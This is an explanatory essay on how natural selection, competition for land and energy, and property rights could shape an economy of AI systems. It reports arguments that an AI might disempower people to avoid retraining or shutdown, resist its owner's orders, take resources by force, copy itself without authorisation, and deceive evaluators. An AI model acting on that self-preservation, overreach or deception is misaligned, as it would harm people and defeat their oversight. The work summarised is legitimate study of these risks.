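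Suppose that one machine in 1,000 has a software fault that makes it produce 1 per cent more copies per round than the others. The copies inherit the fault, nobody notices, and nothing else changes. The ratio of faulty machines to normal ones then grows by 1 per cent a round:

ratio after n rounds = (1 ÷ 999) × 1.01ⁿ

After 500 rounds, about 13 per cent of the machines have the fault. Faulty machines become the majority around round 694 and make up 95 per cent after 1,000 rounds, even if the total number of machines never rises. Those 1,000 rounds would take less than three years if each lasted a day, or a millennium if each lasted a year.

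In a real market, buyers might avoid the faulty machines or pay less for them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) works out when prices would be enough to stop them from spreading.

### An economy with three goods

Their model has hardware, electricity and a consumption good. Hardware and electricity together produce output, which can become either new hardware or goods for people. The supply of electricity is fixed, and doubling both hardware and electricity doubles output (economists call this constant returns to scale). Hardware lasts one round, so people can consume only what is left after the economy has replaced it:

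consumption = output − hardware used up

For example, suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and output is 4 × machines × electricity ÷ (machines + electricity).

| Machines | Electricity per machine | Output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. With 300, output is half as large again, but all of it goes into replacing the machines.

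Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software contains a number, h. The first h units of output become new machines with the same software, and the rest becomes consumption goods. People cannot rewrite the software, but they can cut off the electricity. In the efficient arrangement, h is 1, so each machine replaces itself once and makes one unit of goods.

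If a unit of goods costs 1, a machine and a unit of electricity also cost 1 in this example. A firm pays 2 for its machine and electricity, and earns 2 by selling one new machine and one unit of goods. It breaks even and every market clears, so this is an equilibrium.

To test whether an equilibrium is stable, Ely and Szentes imagine a small change to the software on a few machines, too few to affect prices. If these variants multiply faster than the normal machines, the equilibrium is unstable.

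### When buyers can see what the software does

A variant with an h of 1.5 uses one unit of electricity to make one and a half machines and half a unit of goods. Buyers who can identify its copies might pay nothing for them. The firm would then earn 0.5 from the goods and pay 1 for the electricity, so it would do better to switch the machine off, and the variant would die out without a ban.

But this depends on the variant's price. If buyers would pay 1 for any machine, the firm earns 2 as usual, and the variant's numbers grow by half each round. Both sets of prices are consistent with the efficient equilibrium, because nobody trades the variant until it appears. Ely and Szentes therefore prove only that some efficient equilibria are stable when buyers understand the software perfectly.

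If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, a variant gets as much electricity as any other machine, so it can spread whenever h is above 1. The only stable equilibrium is then the last row of the table, in which people consume nothing. In that equilibrium, machines and electricity are free, and the software would turn any amount of output into machines. No variant can spread, because each machine has only enough electricity to make one replacement.

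### When buyers can almost see it

In the intermediate case, buyers see a reading of how many machines a firm produced, with some random error. Normal machines produce one copy, so if the error is never more than 0.1 either way, any reading up to 1.1 could come from a normal machine. Suppose that owners destroy all the copies whenever a reading is higher than that. Even under this harsh treatment, a variant still multiplies by:

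h × chance of a normal-looking reading

The table below works this out for errors that become steadily rarer as they get larger, and vanish at 0.1.

| Extra copies the variant makes | Chance of detection | Change in its numbers each round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.125% | +0.37% |

Halving the extra copies halves the variant's advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter, because buyers catch a slight variant only when the error in their reading is close to its maximum, which is rare. However accurate the readings are, some deviation is small enough for its advantage to outweigh the risk of detection. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless buyers understand the software perfectly, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which humans consume nothing.

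The proof requires errors to become rarer smoothly towards the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1 per cent variant 5 per cent of the time, and its numbers would shrink by about 4 per cent a round. The smooth case is probably more realistic, though.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem doesn't cover how fast variants spread. In the example, the fastest-spreading variant would take about 1,400 rounds to grow from one machine in 1,000 to half of all machines. With readings ten times as accurate, it would take about 138,000 rounds. Better monitoring might therefore protect people for a very long time even if it never made the efficient equilibrium stable.

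### Changing the assumptions

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests dropping the assumption of constant returns, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. That would limit the number of machines, but if costs rose equally for all machines, some variants would still leave more copies than others.

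The post also suggests richer contracts between people and machines. A machine that wants nothing won't respond to payment, so a contract would have to influence the firm that sells it, for example by making the firm liable for machines that copy themselves too often.

Changing how software is copied is more promising. In the model, every machine loads its own software onto the machines it builds. If a manufacturer installed the software from a master file instead, new machines would not inherit a fault. Even doing this for a random 1 per cent of new machines would stop the faulty machines in the first example, because 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. Comparing a machine's software with the master file would also reveal a tiny change as easily as a large one, so small deviations would lose their advantage. But a master file does not protect against a developer releasing a new version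 without realising that it favours making machines.

Buyers in the model also judge a machine by a single reading. If there were a register of each machine's descent, they could average the readings for a whole family. With independent errors like those in the table, about 70 readings would put the average for the 1 per cent variant two standard errors above normal. The variant would become easier to detect as it spread, because there would be more readings to average. A regulator could require such a register and recall the whole family, but the model has no regulator, and nobody reinspects machines that have passed.

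The theorem therefore gives good reason to doubt that prices alone would keep an automated economy working for people, but it is a poor forecast of what would happen if people also inspected the machines and controlled how they were copied.

### Selection among language models

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) showed that market selection can change AI agents that know nothing about the market. The researchers gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and had them do arithmetic for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, they replaced it with a new one that received a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

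In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 for each token they wrote, so a typical agent initially lost about 200 a round. In a third, the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first and last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 → 443 |
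| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been trying to save money. The market that charged for tokens kept the agents with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Those agents wrote less and got more answers wrong, because the model needs to write out its working to calculate reliably. Random rewording did not cause the collapse in accuracy, since accuracy rose when the researchers removed agents at random.

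Customers in this market paid for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. Real customers would often notice and leave, so the result applies mainly to work that buyers cannot easily check.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tested whether machines could police each other. An OpenAI model ran 100 simulated farms, which traded hops and barley to make beer. Each farm then chose how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. Every round, 40 farms changed hands, and farms that had invested more were more likely to win them. All the farms began with an instruction to share with people, and some also had rules about whom to trade with.

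| Starting rules | Share of beer that went to people over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Give people at least half | 14% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 22% |
| Also refuse farms that trade with just anyone | 27% |
| As above, but relax the rules when sharing is rare | 33% |

Refusing to trade slowed the decline but did not stop it. Under the first three sets of rules, people were getting only about 6 per cent of the beer by the last 20 rounds, even though the farms could read each other's instructions. Some of the decline may not be due to selection, because the farms also revised their own instructions after each round.

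### Wild animals or domestic ones

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued more broadly that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. Selection requires only variation, differences in success, and inheritance. AI systems vary, companies keep and copy the successful ones, and new versions resemble old ones. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents, which would tend to be deceptive, hungry for power and only weakly bound by morals. For example, an agent willing to deceive a supplier has all the options of an honest agent, plus those that require deception.

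Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. People killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, which made many breeds meek and obedient. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction and which traits they select for. People decided which AI systems to develop and release, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

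They add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. They also warn that domesticated does not mean safe, since an army could select AI systems for killing, just as people have bred fighting dogs. If AI systems began to copy themselves unsupervised and compete for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's fears. (In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls it strange that discussions of AI risk pay more attention to instrumental convergence than to selection, which is a proven way of producing selfish creatures.)

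The comparison with breeding is persuasive if breeders can see what they are selecting. In Ely and Szentes's model, people own the electricity and choose which machines to buy, so they control reproduction, yet the machines stop serving them. A dog breeder notices when a dog bites, but a buyer may not notice that a machine puts an extra half per cent of its output into copies. Boudry and Friederich can reply that people would react long before consumption reached zero. A fall in consumption from 100 units to 90 would be obvious, even if nobody knew which machines had caused it. To reverse the fall, people would have to trace those machines or start again from older software.

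The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels see a deeper problem with the comparison with animal breeding. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeders selected for traits that did not help animals escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which does help with escape. They also argue that any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, similarly concludes that selection favours both ability and deception if deceiving human evaluators helps an AI reproduce more than its real ability alone would.

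Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but it shows that people's control over copying is not guaranteed.

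Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when selection would favour helpful AI. In their model, systems that share software and infrastructure can fail together, and people help to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, a lineage of AI systems can do better in the long run by using some of its resources to help people. This advantage depends on people identifying the helpful systems accurately, and it disappears if AI systems become able to restore themselves. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because the burden falls on whoever does the checking while everybody shares the benefit.

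## Competition between people and machines for land, energy and computing power

A field can grow wheat or hold solar panels that power a data centre. Who gets it depends on how much each bidder can pay and on whether everyone respects the owner's decision. Such conflicts are likely to become more common as the number of machines grows, because people and machines both need land, energy and computing power.

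### People and machines as the same kind of entity

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) imagines a visitor from another galaxy who sees people constantly checking little black boxes, and cannot tell which is in charge. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek instead describes both as entities with the same four properties:

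- They absorb resources.
- They supply services, such as labour.
- They behave in a regular way, which an economist can describe as if they had preferences.
- They grow or decline in number, depending on how much they absorb.

"Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, but the economic function is the same. Since people and machines share whatever the economy produces, the market clears when:

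Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

Xʰ and Xᵐ are the resources that people and machines absorb, and Y is total output. Output depends on the labour of people and machines (Lʰ and Lᵐ), on how productive each is (Aʰ and Aᵐ), and on T, an input in fixed supply, such as land. For a given output, the more machines absorb, the less is left for people. But machines also add to output, so people can still be better off.

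Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied this to US figures for the second quarter of 2018. He counted consumption, 68 per cent of GDP, as human absorption and investment, 18 per cent, as machine absorption. He warned that the second figure is far too low, because companies count most of what their machines use as a running cost. But investment also includes new houses, which mainly serve people.

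### The absorption frontier

Korinek's absorption frontier shows every combination of people and machines that an economy could support indefinitely. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works out a simple version in which machines can do any human job. For example, suppose that the amount of land is fixed, that each person and each machine needs 1 unit of output a year, and that:

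output = 10 × √(people + machine productivity × machines)

Without machines, this economy supports 100 people. If a machine does the same work as one person, the total is still 100, so every machine takes the place of a person. If a machine does the work of six people, the possibilities are:

| Machines | People | Output | People's share of income from land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
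| 40 | 160 | 200 | 100% |
| 120 | 180 | 300 | 100% |
| 240 | 160 | 400 | 70% |
| 400 | 100 | 500 | 36% |
| 600 | 0 | 600 | 0% |

The first 120 machines produce more than they consume, so they help to support more people. After that, the land is so crowded with people and machines that each extra machine adds less to output than it consumes. Total output still rises, and it is highest when no people are left.

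A machine has to be more than twice as productive as a person before it helps at all. In the economy of 100 people, one more worker adds only half a unit, because the land is already in use, so a machine that did the work of two people would add exactly what it absorbed. Korinek's general condition for machines to support more people is:

(1 − α) × machine productivity ÷ machine needs > human productivity ÷ human needs

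Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of land, which is one half in the example.

The good and bad outcomes differ in the last column of the table. With 120 machines, an extra worker adds only a sixth of a unit, so in a competitive market wages cover a sixth of what people need and income from land covers the rest. Korinek points out that this outcome could mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are free but poor, earning just enough to keep running. The economy moves further along the frontier as machines acquire the land.

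The model assumes that people have children until everyone has only the bare minimum, as the economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. People in rich countries don't behave like this. If the population stayed at 100 instead of shrinking, people would get poorer as machines were added, from about 1.7 units each with 120 machines to 1 unit each with 400.

### Why land and energy are the danger

If people could produce more of everything, including land, machines could multiply without taking anything away from them. Korinek therefore identifies the scarcity of irreproducible factors as the mechanism that endangers humanity. He shows that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and numbers eventually fall towards zero, with three exceptions:

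- People keep all the income from land and other fixed resources, and machines have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
- Machines cannot do without some good that only people can help to make.

The third exception becomes less likely as machines improve. The second might hold for a while, since machines have little use for a vineyard, but almost everything people consume takes energy to produce. That leaves the first, which depends on law and on whether anyone can enforce it.

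Computing power is different because factories can make more chips. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expected the cost of a given amount of computing to fall considerably, even though a leading chip then sold for about $60,000. He thought that housing, energy and food might become more expensive relative to computers and robots. Even resources whose supply is fixed for decades may eventually become more plentiful. Korinek noted that expensive land encourages people to build skyscrapers and could eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth. Nuclear fusion could ease the shortage of energy.

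Automation does not always make land dearer, even when land is fixed. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who divide their spending between automated goods, a fixed good such as land, and everything else. The total rent on land is:

rent = a constant × (total resources − resources used to make automated goods)

If the constant is 1, total resources are 100 and automated goods use 40 of them, the rent is 60. Suppose automation then cuts the cost of each automated good to a tenth. If people buy five times as many, these goods use only 20 and the rent rises to 80, because people have more left to spend on land. The rent stays at 60 if they buy ten times as many, and falls to 40 if they buy fifteen times as many.

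The same reasoning applies to computing. In one of Song's simulations, demand for the output was fixed and technology kept improving, so the income from owning a fixed stock of computing power fell almost to zero. In another, a hard limit on how much the computers could produce continued to restrict output, and that income rose from about 446 to 607. An old stock of chips could therefore lose its value while a scarce connection to the electricity grid remained valuable.

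All the buyers in Song's model are people. Machines that wanted land or energy for themselves would be additional bidders, so rents could rise even when the model predicts a fall.

### Getting ahead within the law

Korinek divides the ways in which machines could gain resources into those inside the system of property rights and those outside it. Inside it, machines might start with some property, and then accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people. (Whether the law should let them own anything is a separate question.)

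A small start can be enough. If machines hold 1 per cent of all wealth and increase it by 10 per cent a year, while the other owners increase theirs by 3 per cent, the machines draw level when:

(1 ÷ 99) × (1.10 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ = 1

This happens after about 70 years.

| Year | Machines' share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 30 | 7% |
| 50 | 21% |
| 70 | 50% |
| 100 | 88% |

Human owners could buy shares in the same businesses, so a gap in returns might not last. But a gap in patience could have the same effect. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, model an AI that owns capital and spends some of its income on its own goals. If it values each year's spending at γ times the previous year's, it spends a fraction 1 − γ of what it has at the end of the year and reinvests the rest. Before tax, its capital is therefore multiplied each year by:

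γ × A

A is what one unit of capital becomes in a year. If £100 becomes £112, an AI with a γ of 0.98 reinvests about £110, while a human owner with the same kind of preferences but a γ of 0.92 reinvests about £103. The AI's fortune therefore grows by roughly 10 per cent a year and the human's by 3 per cent, even though both earn the same return.

After 70 years, the human owners in this example have about eight times as much wealth as they started with. But total wealth is about 16 times as large, so if everybody keeps spending the same fraction of their wealth on land, its price will be about 16 times as high too. The human owners could then afford eight times as many of the goods whose prices had not changed, but only half as much land.

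The example is also sensitive to the growth rates. If machines' wealth grew by 5 per cent a year, it would take about 239 years to catch up. At 10 per cent, it would reach nearly 800 times its original level after 70 years, but a shortage of land or energy would probably slow its growth before then.

### Taking resources outside the law

Korinek's example of acquisition outside the law is a computer virus, which uses other people's computers without paying. He also mentions brute force and the possibility that more intelligent machines could outwit people.

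Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, asks how far a machine would go in taking resources. He starts from the "jungle" economy that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in 2007, in which the strong can take everything from the weak without giving anything up. A machine stronger than every person would take all the resources only if having more would still help it when it already had nearly everything. A machine that could make paperclips only from metal would leave wood alone, though it might use some of its resources to find out how to make paperclips from wood.

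Gans then assumes that the machine must use resources to gain power. Suppose the weakest people own 30 units of resources, a middle group owns 40 and the strongest own 30. The machine can rob the first group without using any resources, but it must use 15 units to become strong enough to rob the second and another 50 to rob the third. It will rob the first two groups and leave the third alone. The resources needed to gain power can therefore protect some people even from a machine that always seeks more, but in this example they protect only the strongest group.

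His most surprising result is that a paperclip machine might choose to stay weak. If it can gain power only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power, the specialist will be stronger and may take the paperclip machine's resources too. The machine then faces the same control problem as people do, so it leaves the specialist switched off.

The argument holds only if the machine cannot improve itself directly or build a specialist that reliably shares its goal. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal, and says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible.

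Gans also concludes that a machine without the power to take things would have to trade for them, so people "cannot be made worse off" by its existence. That doesn't follow if its trades can change prices. If the machine rents a field for a data centre, the landowner gains, but a farmer who had no part in the deal may then have to pay more for a field.

### How the machine's motive changes the outcome

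The growth example assumes that the machines always want more wealth. The outcome could be very different if they wanted only a limited amount. A machine that started with 1 unit out of 100 and wanted only 10 would have them in about 24 years. If it then stopped accumulating while other owners kept getting richer, it would have little more than 1 per cent of all wealth in year 70. In Gans's jungle, the same machine would take 10 units and leave the rest.

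But even if each machine wants only a limited amount, the total they want grows with their number. A hundred machines that were each satisfied with 10 units would need 1,000 between them, ten times as much as everyone had at the start. If such machines could copy themselves freely, their modest wants would do little to protect people.

Machines that want nothing could also compete with people for land on behalf of their owners. Korinek and Lockwood consider an AI industry whose few owners already consume almost as much as they want, so it reinvests nearly all its profits. They model this industry in the same way as an AI with its own goals. In both cases, the machines take up the land and most people get very little from them. The same could happen without any owner intending it, if machines that make more machines spread as they do in Ely and Szentes's model.

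A human owner who decided to sell a data centre and give its land to a town would only need to order it, whereas a machine with an open-ended goal would have a reason to resist the change.

### Groups of agents sharing a scarce resource

Machines would also compete with each other. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven small language models that repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, much as electric cars might compete for charging points. The resource could serve between one and six agents at a time. The agents saw how many had tried to use it in recent rounds, but not how many it could serve.

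Groups of different models that adapted to their results almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about half of the agents. When it could serve fewer, they overloaded it more often than simple agents that chose independently at random. Johnson therefore suggests that seven cars sharing two charging points should all run the same cheap software, while seven cars sharing five would do better with varied models that learn.

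The comparison is somewhat unfair because Johnson set the probability that the simple agents would try for the resource to match its capacity. In the version where agents also formed groups, he programmed the rules for joining and leaving. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, though Johnson reports that larger commercial models did even worse in the same game.

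He also found that when the resource could serve only one agent, some agents in these groups won 84 per cent of the time, even though the resource was overloaded in about 92 per cent of rounds. The game also counted staying away from an overloaded resource as a win. An agent could have won at most about 8 per cent of rounds by using the resource, so the winners were mostly those that had learned to stay away.

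In other experiments, agents can permanently deplete a resource. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, has language models share resources such as a fishery, which recovers only if they limit their catch. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes this mainly to the models' poor reasoning about the long-term effects of what they took. All the agents in GovSim had the same rights, though, so their failures are weak evidence of what a much stronger agent would do to weaker ones.

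*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents govern a similar fishery. They could pass laws, fine each other for excessive catches, share resources and expel members. When fish were plentiful, self-government increased the share of groups in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the fishery could not support all five, the advantage disappeared. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, but voted them down. They were much less willing to expel anyone when they had resources in reserve.

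The most capable agent does not necessarily do best under scarcity. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents stopped running once they had used up their tokens, so thinking shortened the time they could run. Smaller models were unexpectedly resilient. When the agents were competing, some gave each other self-serving advice.

These experiments involved no people, and some of the failures may disappear as models improve. Still, the experiments suggest that competition between machines would not automatically leave more for everyone else, because agents that exhaust a fishery or overload a power supply also deprive people of it.

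### Whether trade would protect people

Many economists would argue that people could always trade with machines, however capable the machines became, because of comparative advantage. A machine that was better than people at everything would still gain by concentrating on the work where its advantage was greatest and buying other things from people.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that there might be no such trade. In its model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, and each agent always spends the same fractions of its money on its own products and on those of others. Suppose one agent buys everything from a second. The second agent ends up with all the money if it buys only its own products, but with only half on average if it buys everything from the first. Buying from the first agent is therefore worthwhile only if a dollar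 spent on the first agent's products is worth at least twice as much to the second agent as a dollar spent on its own. Trade between the two requires this to be true for both.

Cai and colleagues then consider two superintelligent agents and two less capable ones, and assume that the superintelligent agents offer every buyer better value per dollar. The superintelligent agents never buy from the other two. The less capable agents would run out of money if they bought from the superintelligent ones, so the agents in each pair trade only with each other.

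The model reaches this result partly by fixing how much a dollar buys. In an ordinary market, people could lower their prices until the machines found something worth buying. People could also sell any land they owned that the machines needed, since the machines could not produce it more cheaply themselves. In the model, people neither gain nor lose from superintelligence, because there is no land or energy for the two groups to compete over.

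Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect some trade, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned from it. Suppose a tutor earns £60 a day and spends £40 on food and rent. AI tutors then push the tutor's earnings down to £30, while new data centres push the cost of food and rent up to £50. The tutor still gains from teaching, since £30 is better than nothing, but can no longer pay for food and rent. Korinek makes the same point about horses, which still have a comparative advantage over people in some tasks but lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine.

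The weaker party could refuse to trade and live off the land, but only if it had some. Song's model shows how much this matters. When people spend equal amounts on land and on the other goods that automation has not made cheap, a person's share of the available land depends equally on two things:

share of land used = ½ × share of purchasing power + ½ × share of land owned

Purchasing power here excludes income from land and spending on automated goods. Someone who owned an average amount of land, but whose purchasing power fell to a tenth of the average, could still use 55 per cent of the average amount of land. A tenant with the same purchasing power could use only 5 per cent. When machines bid up the price of land, both face higher costs, but the owner also receives a higher rent.

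## Letting AI systems own property

Landowners can gain when machines bid up the price of land, but the machines cannot gain this way because the law does not let them own anything. Some legal scholars and AI researchers want to change this, mostly because they think machines that owned property would be less dangerous to people.

### What the law allows now

An AI agent can control money without owning it. A program with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, just as a person can. The agent that emailed Bruce Schneier had $4.75 in such a wallet, but it could not have sued if its operator had taken the money.

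*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the legal status of AI systems in the United States. An AI system has no legal rights or duties, however capable it is, and it belongs to its creator, who can copy, change or delete it. Anyone who makes a deal with the system can refuse to pay, and the creator can take any payment the system receives.

An owner does not have to be human. A company is a legal person, so it can hold assets, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AI systems have no such status, although the European Parliament suggested one, "electronic persons", in 2017. The nearest substitute is a company that lets an AI run its business, but the company would own the money and its shareholders would own the company. *How to Count AIs* also points out that Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons,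 so an AI could not be a director there.

Some US states have explicitly ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

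In 2026 Argentine President Javier Milei's government proposed a company-law reform that would create "automated companies", which could operate through AI agents without employing anyone. The company, rather than the AI, would hold the rights, duties and assets, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that the company would also be liable for any damage its AI caused.

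Reports differ on how much human involvement the original bill required. Corporate lawyers told CNA that an automated company would need a human administrator. iProfesional cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the bill as allowing AI agents to sit on boards in place of people.

Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the Senate's committee debate resumed in August and that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promised to require automated companies to have responsible humans. In Minutouno's *No hay imputación sin personas*, a judge and a prosecutor warn that courts could not hold anyone liable for a fraud without an identifiable person behind the algorithm. More than 30 organisations asked Bullrich to drop automated companies altogether, and C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* noted that her changes had yet to appear.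 The bill was still in the Senate in late September, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, combines automated companies with rules on identifying their beneficial owners.

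### Why both sides might strike first

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, would go much further than Milei. They want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who wrongs them. Their argument is about human safety, so it does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

It concerns AIs whose goals differ at least partly from people's and that can anticipate what people will do. These AIs are also moderately powerful, meaning they have some chance of escaping human control or defeating people but would run a real risk in trying.

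Salib and Goldstein argue that, under present law, such an AI would be in danger from its owner. A company would gain by replacing an AI that shared 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shared 80 per cent. The AI would expect to be replaced, and would expect the government to side with the company if it resisted. Its safest course might be to disempower people in general.

The table shows their model of the conflict. In each cell, the first number is what the AI gets and the second is what people get. An attack by people includes anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, such as deleting or retraining it.

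| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So the AI attacks no matter what it expects people to do, and people reason the same way. Both sides end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

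The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They reflect assumptions that a successful attacker gains the resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than defending. These assumptions are plausible, but changing them can change the result. If a surprise attack brought only 2,500, each side would prefer to leave the other alone as long as it expected the same in return.

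Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose people keep the AI working for them but have to treat it better, and the two sides share 5,000. The AI would rather fight unless it gets more than 1,000, and people would rather leave it alone unless they get more than 3,000. Giving the AI 1,500 and people 3,500 satisfies both, but if there were only 3,999 to share, no split would. And because people would lose whatever the AI gained from this right, it would have reason to expect them to take the right away.

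### Making trade worth more than war

Trade is different because it can leave both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In the model, each side gains 3 units from an honest trade. Without enforceable contracts, either side could gain 5 by cheating, so neither would trade. A court that made cheaters pay damages would remove the incentive to cheat.

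The AI would need property rights too, or anyone could take what it earned. It would also need the right to sue over damage to itself, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

No court could enforce a peace treaty between AIs and humanity, since the side that broke it might leave nobody to sue. But courts could enforce small trades, and the gains add up:

1,667 × 3 = 5,001

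After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 that it could have got from a surprise attack. According to Salib and Goldstein, both sides would therefore choose trade out of self-interest. They cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. (This is evidence about human voters, and says little about what a machine would do.)

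The conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the 5,000 from an attack replaces everything the attacker has already earned from trade. In practice, an AI would keep the benefit of any computing time it had already used, so only future trades would count against attacking. An AI that expected fewer than 1,667 more trades would do better to attack, however long it had traded peacefully.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, and suggest that including it would only increase the number of trades required. But if an AI values each trade slightly less than the one before, there is a limit to what even an endless series is worth to it:

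value of trading forever = 3 ÷ discount per trade

With a discount of 0.05 per cent per trade, the series is worth 6,000 and the AI should keep trading. With a discount of 0.1 per cent, it is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough. The same is true of an AI that doesn't discount but sees a 0.1 per cent chance, at each trade, that the arrangement will collapse. Larger gains from each trade or smaller rewards for attacking would make peace more secure.

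Even when trade is worth more than war, each side has to trust the other to keep trading. If p is the chance that the other side will trade, and V is what a future of trade is worth, trading is the better choice when:

p × V > p × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

| Value of a future of trade | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Salib and Goldstein recognise that humans and AIs might still attack each other. This is one reason they would grant the rights before AIs became dangerous. People could make weak AIs work for nothing, so letting those AIs keep some of their earnings would show that the promise was sincere. The donations that Greenblatt and Fish made on Claude's behalf were a small step in this direction.

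### If AIs no longer need people

The trading argument fails if people have nothing left that AIs want. People could sell land and other resources for a while, but would then have to sell their labour. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that AIs might still buy that labour, even if they were better than people at everything.

They accept that this depends on what the AIs are short of. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it could save them for the search by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, it would do better to maintain the servers itself, because people use energy too and do the work less efficiently. It would then have an incentive to take the energy and let people starve. Korinek expects computing to become cheap relative to energy,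 which would make the second case look more likely in the long run.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs that own property would have a stake in the legal order, and would hesitate to rob people because doing so would make everyone's property less secure. His argument does not assume that AIs will want to hire anyone. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

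Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and enough force to take everything Alaskans own. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that all the other owners would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing.

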